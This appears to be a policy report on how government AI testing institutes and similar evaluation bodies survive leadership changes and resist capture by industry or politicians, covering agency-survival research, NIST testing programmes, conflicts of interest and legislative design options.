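Lewis concluded that insulated agencies lasted significantly longer than others, and he offered two reasons. A president cannot easily close an agency that only Congress can abolish. An agency that presidents cannot steer is also likely to stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. Fixed terms and party limits help separate the two explanations because they do little to make closure harder. If they still predict a longer life, the second reason must explain part of the difference. Boin and colleagues report that in the 2003 book these two features were associated with a lower risk of closure. But Lewis had no direct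 measure of how closely an agency's policies matched Congress's wishes, so he had to assume that part of the argument.

The New Deal bodies allow a cleaner comparison, because they all opened in the same few years under the same party. The 25 that Congress created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, and the eight created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the other 30 bodies fit neither category and the published averages imply that they lasted about 27 years on average. Congress also probably passes laws for bodies it already means to keep, so part of the gap reflects political support that came before the statute.

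The party that had created the New Deal bodies, rather than a hostile successor, usually closed them. Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress for 83% of the closures. Some of the bodies had been set up to relieve the Depression and had finished their work. A testing body could end the same way if its founders decided they no longer needed it.

### Two ways around a statute

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The office had most of the protections that Lewis studied: its own statute, a director with a six-year term, a governing board split evenly between the parties, and independence from the president. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and ended the office's funding the following year, presenting this as a saving in Congress's own budget. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many of them also resented the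 office's expansion into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its original job. The previous Democratic majority had overlooked this expansion.

The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it. The office's protections all guarded against presidents or one-party control of its board, and none could make a new majority fund it. The Bureau of Mines, with more than 1,200 staff, also lost its appropriation in 1995 and closed within three months. The US Geological Survey, another scientific body that Republicans had listed for elimination that year, survived.

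In 2025 the executive branch dismantled agencies without waiting for Congress. USAID, the foreign aid agency, had survived what Lewis called significant efforts to eliminate it in 2001. The administration put more than 4,700 of its workers on leave and dismissed another 1,600, according to a tally by AllSides, a news aggregator, and moved what remained into the State Department. The Minority Business Development Agency, which belongs to the Commerce Department like the US institute, had received a permanent statutory basis in 2021. American University (2026) reported that it lost 51% of its staff in 2025. Both agencies' statutes remained in force during the cuts.

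Most people who left the government that year were not formally laid off. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* attributes a drop of about 220,000 civilian employees between January and November to pressure campaigns, incentives to leave, and firings. American University counted 322,000 departures over the year, only 24,000 of them involuntary. The number of formal layoffs is therefore a poor measure of what an agency has lost. APS News (2026) found no formal layoffs at NIST in the government's personnel data, although federal science agencies overall lost many more people than they hired.

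The older research misses this kind of damage. Carpenter and Lewis left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffectual, because they thought such cases were rare and usually ended in formal closure. By their measure, the Pentagon's testing office still counts as surviving after losing most of its civilian posts. A closure rate from their data is some evidence about the first point of durability, legal existence, but much less about the other four.

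R-bloggers' *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs*, which reproduces an analysis by the political scientist Adam Bonica, shows that layoffs fell disproportionately on agencies with a liberal reputation. This is consistent with Lewis's finding that agencies are most at risk when their opponents hold power. It doesn't prove a political motive, since an agency's reputation may be related to its size or the type of work it does.

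### From whole agencies to small teams

None of these studies was designed for a team of 30 or 100 specialists. Lewis left out advisory commissions, research institutions, and offices too small to appear in the government's manual, so his study would probably have excluded the US institute. He found no clear link between an agency's size and its risk of being abolished, but he was comparing medium-sized agencies with large ones. Bonica's comparison covers only agencies with more than 500 staff.

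The effect of a hostile president probably carries over to a small technical team, because it depends on who holds power rather than on the size of the staff. The difficulty of closing a large agency carries over less well. A large agency has thousands of employees, clients who depend on it and legal duties that someone else would have to take on, while a small team has few of these. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians need less evidence of failure to close a body when closure is easier, so a single embarrassing test result might be enough for them to close a small unit, even if a large department could survive a scandal.

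A small unit can also escape attention. If politicians learn about agencies from rare events that reach the news, a team that never makes the news gives them no reason to act. The AI institutes don't have this protection, because their subject is in the news every week.

Research on American agencies also applies less well to Britain. A party with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal a law far more easily than a new president can persuade both houses of Congress to repeal one. Lewis cites Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argued that formal structures offer a government body little protection in two-party parliamentary systems. They argued that governments there do better to spread the body's benefits widely and organise the people who use it, so that closing it becomes politically damaging. A statute would therefore protect the UK institute less than a similar law would protect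 the American one.

### The face recognition tests

NIST has tested face recognition software since about 2000, through five changes of party in the White House. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have never seen. It counts how often each program matches photographs of two different people and how often the program fails to match two photographs of the same person. NIST then publishes the results under the developers' names.

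In 2019 NIST reported on 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. In tests that compared one photograph with another, many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for African American and Asian faces than for white ones. This was bad news for the companies and for the police and border agencies that used such products, but NIST kept testing and publishing the results.

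Three features may explain why NIST's face recognition tests have lasted. First, the task is narrow and the right answer is known in advance, since two photographs either show the same person or do not. A politician who dislikes a result therefore has trouble calling it a matter of opinion. Second, the method is open, so a company with a poor score can see how NIST arrived at it. Third, and most important, vendors would lose something if the tests ended, because a high ranking helps them sell to governments and they can get one without paying for a trial of their own. These vendors are the kind of organised users that Moe and Caldwell recommended.

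One success cannot prove that these three features keep a body open. A body with a 5% yearly risk of closing still has about a 26% chance of lasting 26 years. If the tests count as a federal programme, with a yearly risk of about 1%, the chance is 77%, and their survival needs little explanation. They also belong to an old standards agency, cost little, and attracted little political attention for most of their history, which may have helped them last. The three features explain why companies keep volunteering and why NIST can publish bad results better than they explain the tests' survival. The US institute has found publication the harder of those two to achieve.

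### NIST's 2026 platform

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies a similar method to general AI models. According to its overview and road map, NIST (2026), data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a meaningful task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests on data that the developers cannot train on. A public leaderboard will name each model and show its scores with margins of uncertainty.

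This copies much of the face recognition tests. Participation is voluntary, the test data stay secret, and anyone who accepts the rules can enter. NIST will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which leaves officials little room to favour a company. NIST has more discretion over the data, because in the early phases it will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects from them.

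The platform's scope is less settled. It began with three narrow image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, but NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks across many fields. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting a model's results on the present tasks to carry over to new ones. A buyer can learn something about how face recognition software will do its job from its score on that task, but little about a general chatbot from a few scores on unrelated tasks.

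AITE's three opening tasks measure how well models perform. None tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described AITE as focused on the safety of AI models. AITE therefore does not replace the US institute's work, but it could show buyers how to compare products.

It is too early to say whether vendors will want the score. The platform opened with results from a single model, and the first evaluation period was due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Face recognition companies volunteer for testing because their customers ask about accuracy. Few customers choosing an AI office assistant will ask how well it reads images of quantum dots, so for now a leading AI developer has little to gain by entering.

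## Who can capture a government evaluator, and how would it show?

A testing body can survive for decades and still end up serving the companies it tests, which social scientists call capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to fight the young Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that as the commission aged, it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things".

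The economist George Stigler made the best-known argument about regulatory capture in 1971. He claimed that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that officials then design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which lets established members of a trade keep newcomers out. He advised researchers to infer a rule's real purpose from who gains by it.

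### What would prove it

Stigler's method finds capture almost everywhere. As the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They want to see three things:

1. A model of the public interest, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong.
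2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

A motive alone does not prove capture. If a son quarrels with his father days before the father's murder, they write, the police have a suspect but no grounds for conviction. They likewise treat Olney's letter as one interested man's prediction. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the American market, the closest case to full proof, but even it falls short on the third point.

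An evaluator's agreement with industry does not prove capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and scholars long assumed that existing stations had arranged this to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer study found no sign that the stations had tried to do so. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Likewise, when the US institute agreed with Anthropic that Fable 5's safeguards were strong, the simplest explanation was that the safeguards were strong.

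The first requirement is the hardest to meet for AI. Engstrom (2013) noted that any claim of capture depends on a difficult judgement about what policy would otherwise have been. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that policy could be judged against the aims Congress wrote into law. That works for the Pentagon's testing office, which has a detailed statute. The US and UK institutes have no such statute, so outsiders must measure them against mandates that ministers wrote and can rewrite.

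The institutes also make no rules, so a company has little to gain from them in the way Stigler described. It could still gain an easier test, a delayed report or a favorable summary. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of oversight "corrosive capture", and they think it is now more common than using rules to block competitors. Capture can also come from outside the regulated industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* mentions unions and activists, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds professions that AI threatens, such as law and teaching.

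Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a testing programme produces benefits *B* at a cost *K*, and capture destroys an amount *C* of the benefits. Moss and Carpenter call the capture strong if

B − K − C < η,

where η is the least net benefit that would justify keeping the programme. With benefits of 100, costs of 20 and η at zero, capture stays weak until it destroys 80. A body that goes easy on one developer may therefore still be worth having, and closing it could leave the public worse off. Moss and Carpenter found little credible evidence of strong capture anywhere in American regulation.

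### What researchers have found in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, when the US institute was a few months old. Two interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer. The others were researchers or worked at think tanks, advocacy groups or a foundation, and four of them were in Europe. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

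| Channel | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping university research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture: shaping press coverage | 7 |

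Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried about weak rules or no rules at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

These counts record what experts believed after the interviewer had shown them a list. Leaving out developers' staff reduced one source of bias but also excluded the people who knew most about what the companies intended, and Carpenter and Moss's third requirement is to show that intent. The interviews were also mostly about legislation, not testing.

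In a later, larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, tested it on 25 articles and then applied it to 75 Reuters news stories. They counted 249 instances in the 100 texts. The most common involved shaping public debate and breaking or stretching the law, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but state that they did not measure its extent. Because they counted reported tactics whether or not these changed anything, the study is good evidence that companies try to influence policy but much weaker evidence that they succeed.

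### Developers

Developers' strongest hold over a testing institute is their control of access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute relies on the companies' goodwill. Even without a threat, testers can foresee that if they publish a harsh report, they may get the next model late.

The British evidence so far counts against this kind of capture. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing, and Anthropic disclosed the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The worst loss of access, in September 2026, followed a White House request, and there is no sign that the company was punishing the testers. Capture is harder to judge in the United States because the US institute no longer publishes what it finds in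 American models.

Companies also control most of the information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this knowledge gap among the reasons AI is prone to capture, along with the speed of change and the concentration of resources in a few firms. A former congressional staffer told Wei's team that companies like to argue over technical details because they know them best. But dependence on a company's information does not prove capture. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that officials in complex fields may lean towards industry while honestly pursuing the public interest. He also found that this can still be better for the public than a ban or no oversight.

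Gifts also make an evaluator dependent on the companies it tests. In the deal that ended the June 2026 restrictions, Anthropic promised the government computing power and dedicated staff for its tests. This is substantial help for an institute with $10 million a year, which would struggle to replace it if the company changed its mind. ABC News reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money. This is less risky because OpenAI cannot withdraw an appropriation on its own, though it still gains influence if officials are grateful.

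The prospect of a job may influence an official as much as a gift, since an official who hopes to join a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. One of Wei's interviewees expected movement between government and AI companies to become almost as common as it is in the defence industry, while two others did not yet see it as a major problem. The study's most concrete example was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who took a stake in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption under the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. His case concerned a law, and no comparable case involving a test result has come to light.

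### Political leaders

Leaders can choose who runs an evaluator, rewrite its remit and decide what it publishes. In 2026 the Trump administration did or tried to do all three to the US institute, most clearly when it removed Burns and halted publication. It may also have moved senior staff out. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the institute's senior officials, a large share of the leadership for a team of perhaps 30.

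Elected leaders are entitled to set priorities, so their influence over an evaluator is not always capture. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation is less likely to qualify when voters have repeatedly endorsed it than when an agency acts on its own. Peter Kyle narrowed the UK institute's remit in a public statement to MPs, who could question him about it. A private request to soften a finding would be different, because nobody outside could object to it.

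Political appointments have mattered at other agencies. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of mining accidents by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that political appointees at the federal mine safety agency affected its enforcement beyond any influence from the industry. At the Environmental Protection Agency, the administration replaced an independent research office in 2025 with a unit inside the administrator's office. By June 2026, an official was saying that the administration's priorities swayed the agency's research (Graham 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). The EPA reorganization is the closest precedent for bringing AI testers into the White House.

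GAO, Congress's auditor, might expose such pressure, and it supplied much of the independent evidence about DOGE and the Pentagon's testing office. But it is under pressure too. Trump's nominee to lead it, Eric Ueland, is deputy to Russell Vought at the White House budget office, and Vought has said that GAO "shouldn't exist". Ueland told senators in November 2026 that he would be impartial and not a White House "lackey" (Bracken, 2026, *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*).

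### Security agencies

Classification lets security agencies control who can take part in the debate over which models are dangerous. If the NSA's secret tests lead it to misjudge them, the scientists best able to notice the mistake may never see the tests.

The agency also has interests of its own. It both spies abroad and protects American networks, so a model that is good at hacking is a threat and a possible tool. The agency might overrate a model's danger to keep control of it, or underrate the danger to keep the model available. No public evidence suggests it has done either. But secrecy makes it nearly impossible to meet any of Carpenter and Moss's three requirements, since outsiders can't see whether policy has shifted or who shifted it. Members of Congress and inspectors with security clearances are almost the only check.

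The best available evidence of capture is that officials kept the White House's testing framework from the public although it was unclassified. Protecting secrets cannot fully explain that decision, which suggests that officials had become used to dealing only with people they had invited.

### The evaluators' own circle

The legal scholar James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" when officials adopt an industry's views and sincerely believe that acting on them serves the public. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on competing private regulators, gave a reason to expect this: the people qualified to work for the regulator are often those qualified to work in the industry. Regulators and industry may then share mistaken ideas about which risks matter. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) also listed overlapping professional networks among the subtler causes of capture.

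AI evaluators come from a very small group of people. Those trained at the leading companies may test for what those companies worry about, such as bioweapons and hacking, and pay less attention to ordinary failures in a benefits office. An AI ethics researcher told Wei's team that the focus on AI that generates text and images had drawn attention away from police, military and surveillance uses.

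The shared assumptions could also be too alarmist. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that in new fields, where officials know little, advocacy groups can define the problem early and push policy towards controls. Some critics think evaluators exaggerate the dangers of AI, and others think they ignore the everyday ones. Both groups therefore object that too few kinds of people choose the tests.

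There is little evidence on this question. None of Wei's interviewees suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak had described among financial regulators. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a shared outlook counts as capture only if companies set out to create it. An unintended shared outlook can still lead to poor tests. The best check is to compare what evaluators tested for with later incidents.

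### Three conflicts of interest

David Sacks is the best-documented case. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee, the White House reduced his planned role because he reportedly did not want to give up his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, or become a full-time official. He became an unpaid "special government employee", a status that allows up to 130 days of work in any 365. The Daily Beast's *Trump adviser David Sacks fudges rules to stay in administration* notes that this status spared him Senate confirmation and full financial disclosure.

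The limit allows about half of a normal working year. In a September 2025 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), members of Congress calculated that Sacks would have reached it on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House counted only the days he did the job, and his firm said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. If he worked half of each week, he would have used about 84 of the 167 business days up to the date of the letter, well within the limit. Outsiders could not check this because nobody published the count.

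Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they receive a waiver, and Sacks received two in March 2025. The one for digital assets covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning policies that affect a whole industry rather than a dispute involving one company. It came a month after Trump fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. White House officials wrote that Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to affect his work, according to *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation.

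The main dispute is over how much Sacks and his firm kept. They retained more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. These included the defence contractor Anduril and the coding start-up Replit, according to the campaign group Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. The ethics scholar Kathleen Clark called the waivers a "sham" with no objective analysis behind them.

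A source close to Sacks replied in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* that he had sold his stake in Elon Musk's xAI and begun selling interests in about 90 venture funds. Craft also had to clear every AI and crypto deal with White House ethics staff. These were real sacrifices and answer part of the criticism. But the White House was judging its own adviser, and the public had to take its word that his hundreds of remaining stakes were too small to matter. The record shows that Sacks had a financial motive, but not that he changed any policy for his own benefit. An investor with no holdings might have given the same industry-friendly advice.

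Sacks's term ended in March 2026, and he became co-chair of the president's science and technology council, whose members include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg (Mitchell 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*).

Ian Hogarth's investments raised a similar question when he took over the UK taskforce, because he would be asking the kinds of companies he had invested in for access to their models. The British government said he had agreed to measures including selling his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. His defenders could add that, as an investor, he knew whom to recruit, and that he had publicly called for slowing the race to build more powerful AI. Selling shares removes a financial motive but not friendships or habits of thought. However, a civil servant soon ran the institute alongside him and researchers published under its name, so his own views counted for less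 over time.

The reported objection to Collin Burns was his past employment at Anthropic. The objection had some basis, since he would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models and its competitors' models while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Stepping aside from every Anthropic test would have kept him out of some of the institute's most important work. But the White House treated Burns, a former employee, more harshly than it had treated Sacks, who was still an active investor.

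Universities, nonprofits and intelligence agencies also employ capable evaluators, so defenders of all three men exaggerate if they say that nearly everyone qualified has worked for a developer or invested in one. But academics may depend on companies for computing power, and someone like Adam Beaumont, who came to the UK institute from GCHQ, brings a security agency's outlook. Governments can choose which conflicts of interest to accept more easily than they can avoid them all.

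### One adviser or a hundred staff

A single adviser is easier to influence than an institute. A company that wants to change the president's mind through a trusted aide needs one good relationship, and in June 2026 a single call from Amazon's chief executive got Scott Bessent's attention. To change an institute's findings, a company would have to influence its head, the staff who wrote the tests and anyone who could read the raw results.

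The adviser is also harder to observe. Suppose that each person who sees a finding softened has a 5% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people speaks up is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 5% for one person, 79% for 30 and more than 99% for 100. The 5% is invented, and the assumption of independence is too generous, because staff who fear for their jobs tend to keep quiet together. Still, the public learned of the US institute's informal line to the White House because two former officials talked to a reporter. Had one adviser softened the advice alone, the only witness would have been the person responsible.

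An institution takes longer to capture than an individual, but the effects may last longer. Once a weak test becomes the standard method, new recruits learn it as normal practice, and later reports have to use it to be comparable with earlier ones. Sacks's influence as an adviser shrank when he left the post, but an institute may need new leaders to notice a bad habit and remove it. The institute's files at least give them a way to find it.

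### Signs an outsider can check

Intent seldom shows from outside, so observers have to look for patterns in public records.

An evaluator that publishes results on only some models is more worrying than one that publishes nothing. The US institute's reports since the June 2026 halt have covered only Chinese models. One innocent explanation is that testing an open-weight model requires no agreement with its developer, though this is less convincing because similar voluntary agreements did not stop the institute from publishing results on American models in 2024.

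Readers can spot dropped tests by comparing successive reports on similar models, as Ro Khanna did with the missing findings on Chinese propaganda. Capture by American developers would not explain that omission, because they would have welcomed criticism of a Chinese competitor. A change in political priorities or a small team short of time are more plausible explanations.

A reader can judge whether a developer chose the scope by checking whether the report lists what the testers wanted but did not get. The joint report on Kimi K3 listed these gaps, so readers could discount the result. Outside evaluators often lack access or time, so a report on a private model that mentions no such limits deserves more suspicion than one that mentions several.

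An unexplained change of remit is a warning sign. Kyle gave his reasons in public, so critics could challenge them. The Trump administration has given no reasons for the US institute's informal reporting line.

In a small field, people will move between AI companies and government, and a tester who has worked at a developer may know where to look for faults. But it would be a bad sign if senior evaluators kept leaving for the companies they had just tested while nobody came back, or if most recruits came from one company. A check of the US institute would start with where the people who left in 2026 now work.

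## Which design choices keep evaluation going when leaders change?

Leaders have weakened testing bodies in different ways. Trump's officials closed 18F, Hegseth removed most of the Pentagon testing office's posts, White House officials told the US institute to stop publishing, and a White House request cut the UK institute off from new American models for about six weeks. No single protection covers all of these, and each means giving up some speed, money or influence.

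### A law of its own

A statutory basis helps protect a body from a leader who wants to close it by signing an order. It works less well against a leader who keeps the body but removes most of its staff, as Hegseth did to the testing office. The law still helped that office keep its director, its duties and its yearly report to Congress, and by January 2026 it had regained some of its posts. When GSA closed 18F, no one could identify a legal duty that GSA had stopped performing. A statute that lists a body's duties therefore protects it better than one that only names it.

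The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest of the bills that would give the US institute a basis in statute. It was introduced on 18 June with five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill's text, dated 16 June, would mostly write the present arrangement into law (House Science Committee, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The institute would stay inside NIST, test models by agreement, and have no power to make or enforce rules.

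The Great American AI Act, a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. The research group LawAI calls the institute's role under the draft "quasi-regulatory" because the institute would license the private auditors that every large developer would have to hire. In November 2026, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

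| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home of the institute | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Commerce Department |
| Who tests | The institute, by voluntary agreement | Private auditors with a licence from the institute | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who could stop a release | Nobody, under this bill | A court, at the request of a state or federal attorney general | The commerce secretary |
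| State laws | Unchanged | Overridden for three years where they target model development | States may go further |
| Timing | Ends after five years | Audit rules end after three years | Most measures start after 18 months |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged the SAFE AI Act stronger than two rival bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

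None of these bills is law, and there is little reason to expect quick passage. A bill to establish the institute cleared the House science committee in September 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*), but Congress never passed it. The same committee approved the 2026 bill by 29 votes to 0, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

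### Legal anchors abroad

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, adopted later that year, gave the Commission duties and powers over general-purpose models, and the office carries them out. A future Commission could reorganise the office but would still have to do the work unless the European Parliament and the member states changed the act.

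Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The powers have barely been tested. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The office has not yet been through a change of Commission president, so there is no evidence about whether its work would survive one.

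South Korea provides better evidence about leadership change. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which allows the science minister to run such an institute but does not require it. The president, Yoon Suk Yeol, lost office in April 2025 after declaring martial law, and the opposition's Lee Jae-myung won the election that June. The institute carried on, although the act did not take effect until January 2026. Its place in an established laboratory and support from both main parties probably helped it survive more than the act did.

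The UK institute has no statute and has lasted through two changes of prime minister. Together with the South Korean case, this suggests that a young testing body can survive without legal protection as long as leaders agree that it is useful. A statute matters when leaders stop agreeing, which has not yet happened in either country.

### Who can dismiss the head

A leader who cannot close a body can still replace its head. Congress usually guarded against this by letting the president dismiss the heads of certain agencies only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

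In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be free to remove anyone who uses that power on his behalf. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners from such dismissals.

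The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the members of dozens of similar commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. But the ruling left some protection in place:

- On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct history.
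- It did not decide whether Congress may still protect "inferior officers", whom a department head usually appoints and supervises.
- It accepted that some offices Congress creates may carry no executive power at all.

The director of a testing institute could fall into either of the last two gaps, because the commerce secretary would appoint the director and the institute would only measure and report. In the court's words, an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate "against private parties". An institute that tests by agreement can fairly argue that it does not do this. An institute that could order companies to limit their models, as under the SAFE AI Act, has almost no basis for that argument. No court has ruled on either argument, but reformers face an awkward trade-off, because Congress is less able to shield an evaluator's head from the president as it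 gives the evaluator more power.

Congress has other tools that do not limit dismissal. It can require Senate confirmation, which makes a president defend a choice in public, and it can require a commission to have a quorum or a supermajority before acting. The Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act. Congress can also require a president to explain a dismissal, as it does for the Pentagon's testing director, but this is a weak protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

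Neither the AI Security and Innovation Act nor the Great American AI Act would use these tools. Both would have the commerce secretary appoint the director. The first gives the secretary three months to do so after the law passes but sets no deadline for replacing a director who leaves, so it would not have shortened the vacancy after Chris Fall resigned. Confirmation would not have saved Collin Burns's job either, though it would have made the White House's objection to him public before he started work.

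### The host department

The choice of host department matters because the department's main job can take priority over testing. Commerce exists largely to promote American business. According to Transformer, some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the institute to the Energy, State or Defense departments for that reason. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* examines a Senate bill that would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems. Energy has national security laboratories and computing agreements with AI companies. MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, welcomed the bill.

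But every host has interests of its own. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a dangerous model and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that this leaves no one outside the process with the expertise to catch an error. Moving an office can also weaken it. The UK institute kept its staff and budget when its department was abolished, but the Pentagon's AI office lost its direct reporting line to the deputy secretary when it moved down a level.

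The AI Security and Innovation Act tries to give the institute influence without moving it. The act would guarantee the director a place in "any interagency process" on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This is a good idea, but the guaranteed place would not cover decisions made outside an interagency process. Lutnick's order against Anthropic did not go through an interagency review, as Jeffrey Kessler told Congress, so the clause might have given Fall no right to be heard. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to obtain the institute's written assessment before restricting a model, with a short deadline so that an emergency order need not wait long.

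### Money

An authorisation from Congress permits spending, but an appropriation provides the money. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the institute's present appropriation. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the chairman of the House science committee supported amendments to raise the figure and said it should perhaps be higher still, provided this did not endanger the bill. Transformer reported that a House rule capped the amount at $20 million, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee postponed the question.

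The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for 2027–2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The institute could also charge fees to auditors and large developers. Fees protect a body from a hostile appropriations committee like the one that closed the Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its money. But 18F's dependence on paying clients gave it a reason to please them and did not stop GSA from closing it. Legally required fees from developers would remove the need to win customers, but the institute's budget would then rise and fall with the industry it examines, and officials could still decide how to spend it.

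In 2025, Congress took a more modest step for the Pentagon's testing office by requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the office's legal duties. Congress can still refuse to provide the money, but the requirement makes a deliberate cut visible. The UK government has so far kept its promise to maintain the institute's funding for the rest of the decade, though no law requires ministers to do so.

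### Staff contracts

A leader can shrink a team on short terms, like 18F's, simply by freezing hiring. Permanent posts slow the loss.

The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose an institute has 60 testers on two-year terms with evenly staggered end dates, so that 60 ÷ 24 = 2.5 people leave each month. In a nine-month hiring freeze it loses

2.5 × 9 = 22.5,

or about 23 people, more than a third of the team. Now suppose that half the testers are permanent and that 10% of those leave each year. The 30 people on terms lose 11.25 of their number and the 30 permanent staff lose 30 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 2.25, so about 14 go in all.

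| Contracts for 60 testers | Departures in a nine-month freeze |
|---|---|
| All on two-year terms | About 23 |
| Half on two-year terms, half permanent | About 14 |
| All on four-year terms | About 11 |
| All permanent | About 5 |

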